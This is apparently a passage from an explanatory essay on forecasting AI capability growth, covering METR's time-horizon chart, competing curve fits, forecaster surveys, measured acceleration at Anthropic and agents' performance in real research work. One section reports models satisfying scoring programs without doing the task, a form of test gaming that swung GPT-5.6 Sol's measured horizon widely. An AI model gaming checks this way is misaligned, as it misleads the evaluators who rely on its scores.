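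The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's new tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

These rates give very different forecasts for month-long tasks. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. The horizon would reach that length in January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, and in February 2028 if it doubled every 196 days. Even the later date is about a year and a half earlier than Kwa and colleagues' figures implied, because the horizon had already risen far above their trend line.

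### An S-curve with a ceiling of about three hours

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania, came out in the same month as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It argued that the data supported levelling off about as well as exponential growth. This is the Wharton forecast in Alexander's list of misjudged S-curves. The paper fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

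They give the date of the inflection point but not the ceiling. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so we can estimate the ceiling from the curve's value on that date. On the old tasks, METR put o3, released in April 2025, at 94 minutes and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, at 109. The curve must have been near 100 minutes at the inflection point in early June, so its ceiling was about 200 minutes.

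METR had already published a higher figure in December 2025, when it put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the old tasks, though with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Opus 4.6 then measured about 12 hours on the new tasks. Switching to those tasks raised some recent estimates by as much as 55%, but raising the ceiling by 55% would put it at only 5.2 hours, just below the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. Mythos Preview measured at least three times that raised ceiling.

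The curve's typical miss across the 15 models was only 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured misses in minutes, while METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon and so measures them as ratios. Measuring in minutes gives the early models almost no weight, so the handful of models from late 2024 onwards determined the curve's shape. For example, consider a logistic curve with the same inflection date and a ceiling of 200 minutes that passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's old estimate of 56 minutes. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of 6 seconds in March 2023, when METR had measured 5.4 minutes on those tasks. That is wrong by a factor of about 50, but it counts as a miss of only 5 minutes, less than a 4% miss on the last model would.

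Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't fairly comparable and that they tested both only on the data used to fit them. They expect a plateau because they treat a model's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning that developers began to train into models in 2024. They prove that a product of such curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then at a declining rate until the last inflection, and then levels off. On this view, METR's trend stayed steady because a second technology began to produce gains as those from the first ran out, and the trend would end unless developers found a third.

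In this second model, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until July 2026, so it is roughly five hours in June, when reasoning has half its growth left. If base ability had nearly levelled off by then, the remaining growth could at most double the total, to about ten hours. Opus 4.6 had probably passed that level in February.

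Their stated aim was to "highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and they call continued exponential growth plausible. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its data, partly because early data leave the curve's ceiling almost undetermined. Both are right that the shape of the curve can show little. The later models are evidence against the claim that the inflection had already passed, but not against the idea that growth depends on a series of new methods, since they may have come before gains from reasoning ran out.

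### What forecasters expected

Experienced forecasters who expected growth to continue also guessed too low. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she allowed for a possible speed-up and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this forecast already felt much too conservative. Opus 4.5's horizon was five hours, and Opus 4.6's was already more than halfway from there to her median, measured in doublings.

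She discounts the exact figure because METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it has guessed how long humans take instead of measuring it. The interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that its true horizon could have been almost the same as Opus 4.5's or already well above the 80th percentile of her forecast.

Panels are asked broader questions, such as when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and their answers depend heavily on how it is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and people with an unusually good forecasting record in April and May 2026. It used a demanding definition, under which AI had to outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median date was 2050 among the experts and 2047 in the other group. On Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, the crowd's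 date for a "first general AI system" was October 2032.

The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to move the 2050 estimate earlier, though how much earlier is unclear. Someone could predict every point on METR's chart correctly and still expect that AI won't take over some jobs, such as judging court cases, for decades.

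### Is a task ten times as long ten times as hard?

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, the method from educational testing on which the Epoch Capabilities Index is also based. They let the data determine the shape of the relationship between difficulty and human time, instead of forcing difficulty to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of human time.

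The line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and roughly straight elsewhere. Tasks that take a person half an hour were only slightly harder for models than tasks that take two minutes. A small gain in ability is therefore enough to raise a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes, while a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is also tenfold, requires a much larger gain.

The new curves predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's method did. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals, but the two methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest models.

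Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, rescaled to fit, the points almost matched METR's horizons. So METR's line seems to track something like general ability on these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

The result matters more for tasks longer than any in the test. To project that AI will soon do month-long tasks, a forecaster has to extend both the growth in ability and the relation between human time and difficulty, which nobody has measured beyond about 30 hours. If long tasks are mostly many short steps, difficulty might level off again as tasks get longer, and the horizon would rise quickly. If they require skills that shorter tasks don't, such as noticing after two weeks that the whole approach was wrong, difficulty might rise steeply, and the horizon would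 stall even while ability kept growing.

Outside software, the time a task takes people may poorly predict whether AI succeeds at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that it barely predicted success on questions about videos, and a study that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. For software, they found that it predicts success well overall.

### Past the end of the scale

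By early 2026, METR had few tasks left that the models couldn't do. It had doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, but there were still only 31, and it had timed people on just 5 of them. When it added Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

With few long tasks, each one has a large influence. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, made this complaint about the models of late 2025, when only 14 tasks fell in the range that determined their horizons. One or two extra successes would raise a model's horizon noticeably. Most of those tasks were security puzzles or machine-learning jobs, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do. The post argues that a measure built from the skills companies work on hardest will rise faster than other skills, though it doesn't accuse companies of training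 for METR's chart.

METR's handling of cheating can matter even more. A model may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, and METR then has to decide how to count the attempt. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got a horizon of about 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on that decision. The lowest and highest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of growth even at the 89-day rate. On Cotra's forecast for 2026, the lowest would be below her 20th percentile and the highest above her 80th.

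So by mid-2026 the chart could no longer show whether growth was speeding up, steady or slowing. A capped test can make a trend look as if it has levelled off, just as a thermometer that stops at 50°C would keep reading 50°C while a fire grew hotter. METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks in its 20 November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the update's title, capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure".

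According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment than on coding. In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Training on answers that a computer can check is harder to apply to these tasks. For example, it may take months to see whether a research direction was a good choice.

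### A second speed-up at Anthropic?

METR also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, with access to models the company had not released. It concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The main figure, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

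METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the speed-up. It estimated, with uncertainty, that about 80% of the speed-up came from the use of AI in Anthropic's research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If this estimate is right, it is early evidence of the feedback from AI to AI research described in the previous section.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like a speed-up. But the figure could also be too low if AI takes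 over more of the research.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes a single step up in capability from a faster rate of growth. A step up leaves a company permanently ahead of its old trend by a fixed amount, such as six months, while a doubled rate puts it another year ahead every year. Judging by Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that capability stepped up once, with Mythos, and otherwise grew at its old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, but there are only a few of them, and Anthropic chose which details to publish.

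The top score on Epoch's own index grew at about its usual rate until September 2026. This can be consistent with METR's finding, because one company can speed up while the best score from all companies keeps its pace, especially if that company started behind or holds back its best models. But if the whole field has doubled its speed, public scores should show it over the following year.

METR also gives little weight to Anthropic employees' estimates, in informal polls, that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. We might expect a company whose staff were all 12 times as productive to improve its models more than twice as fast, so either the estimates are inflated or something other than staff time now limits the work.

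### Time horizons in real work

METR was cautious from the beginning about what its chart meant. It wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that models couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote assistant's, and that it was unclear how rising capabilities corresponded to real-world impact. METR later found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. For example, code that passes every test may still be too badly organised for a colleague to use.

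OpenAI has since published results from its own research work in *Research acceleration* (2026). In October 2026, agents completed 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR's formula can turn these success rates into rough time horizons if we assign each group of tasks the geometric mean of its range, which is 2.8 hours for two-to-four-hour tasks and 5.7 hours for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

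| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's trend since 2024 but faster than its original trend. The horizon is also far shorter than on METR's tasks, where Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by March. At 80% success, the horizon hardly grew.

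The energy and technology writer Ramez Naam bases his criticism mainly on the second comparison. He estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from METR's data at 80% success are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google, and that the gap is growing. The table supports him on OpenAI, but it also shows that the result of the comparison depends on the success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time may be good enough for a researcher who checks every result, but a company that wants to leave an agent alone overnight needs a much higher success rate.

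Both implied horizons are rough estimates, and the 80% horizon is the rougher of the two because estimating it requires extending the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data. The groups also mix very different work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. This mix makes success fall more slowly with task length, which lowers the 80% horizon.

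Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may reflect which tasks its researchers chose to delegate. The figures overstate progress if the researchers learned which jobs suit an agent, but understate it if they delegated harder jobs as the models improved. METR's fixed tasks avoid this problem, which is one reason not to replace them with workplace data.

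Tests of finished work point to a similar level of capability to Naam's figures, though not to similar growth. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index.

If agents' performance in real work simply lags behind their performance on tests, the tests are an early indicator. Getting from 2.2 hours to 16 takes 2.9 doublings, so at one doubling every five months, OpenAI's agents would reach Mythos Preview's test level in real work after about 14 months. But if real work needs abilities that the tests leave out, such as judgment, the gap between the two will keep widening and test results will become less and less useful for forecasting performance in real work. Seven months of data from one company aren't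 enough to tell which is happening.

### The line and what happens when it gets there

A chicken that weighed itself every week could forecast its weight quite accurately, but to predict what would happen to it, it would also need to know the weight at which farmers sell their chickens. METR's chart similarly tracks AI capabilities but doesn't show what will happen when they reach a given level, and in late 2026 many of the strongest claims about AI depended on that.

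Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects several such claims. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, with AI improving itself faster and faster. Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The magazine notes that most people who fear such outcomes still think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

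A rising trend supports such a conclusion only if progress on checkable tasks carries over to research as a whole, better research keeps speeding up the next round, and the resulting systems can do in the world what they do in tests. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the outcome could be delayed by years even if the trend continues unchanged. METR reported seeing no important obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but said it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident.

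A steady trend can also have sudden effects, as the jump in the transatlantic speed record shows. An agent that finishes 90% of a job may save little work if a person has to find the unfinished 10%, and the next small improvement may remove the need for that person.

AI models can have some effects long before they can work alone. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed on more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks. Yet the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices that month, 62% more than in September, and 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred working with the newest model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Anyone who expected heavy use only once the time horizon in real work reached a full day would have expected it too late.
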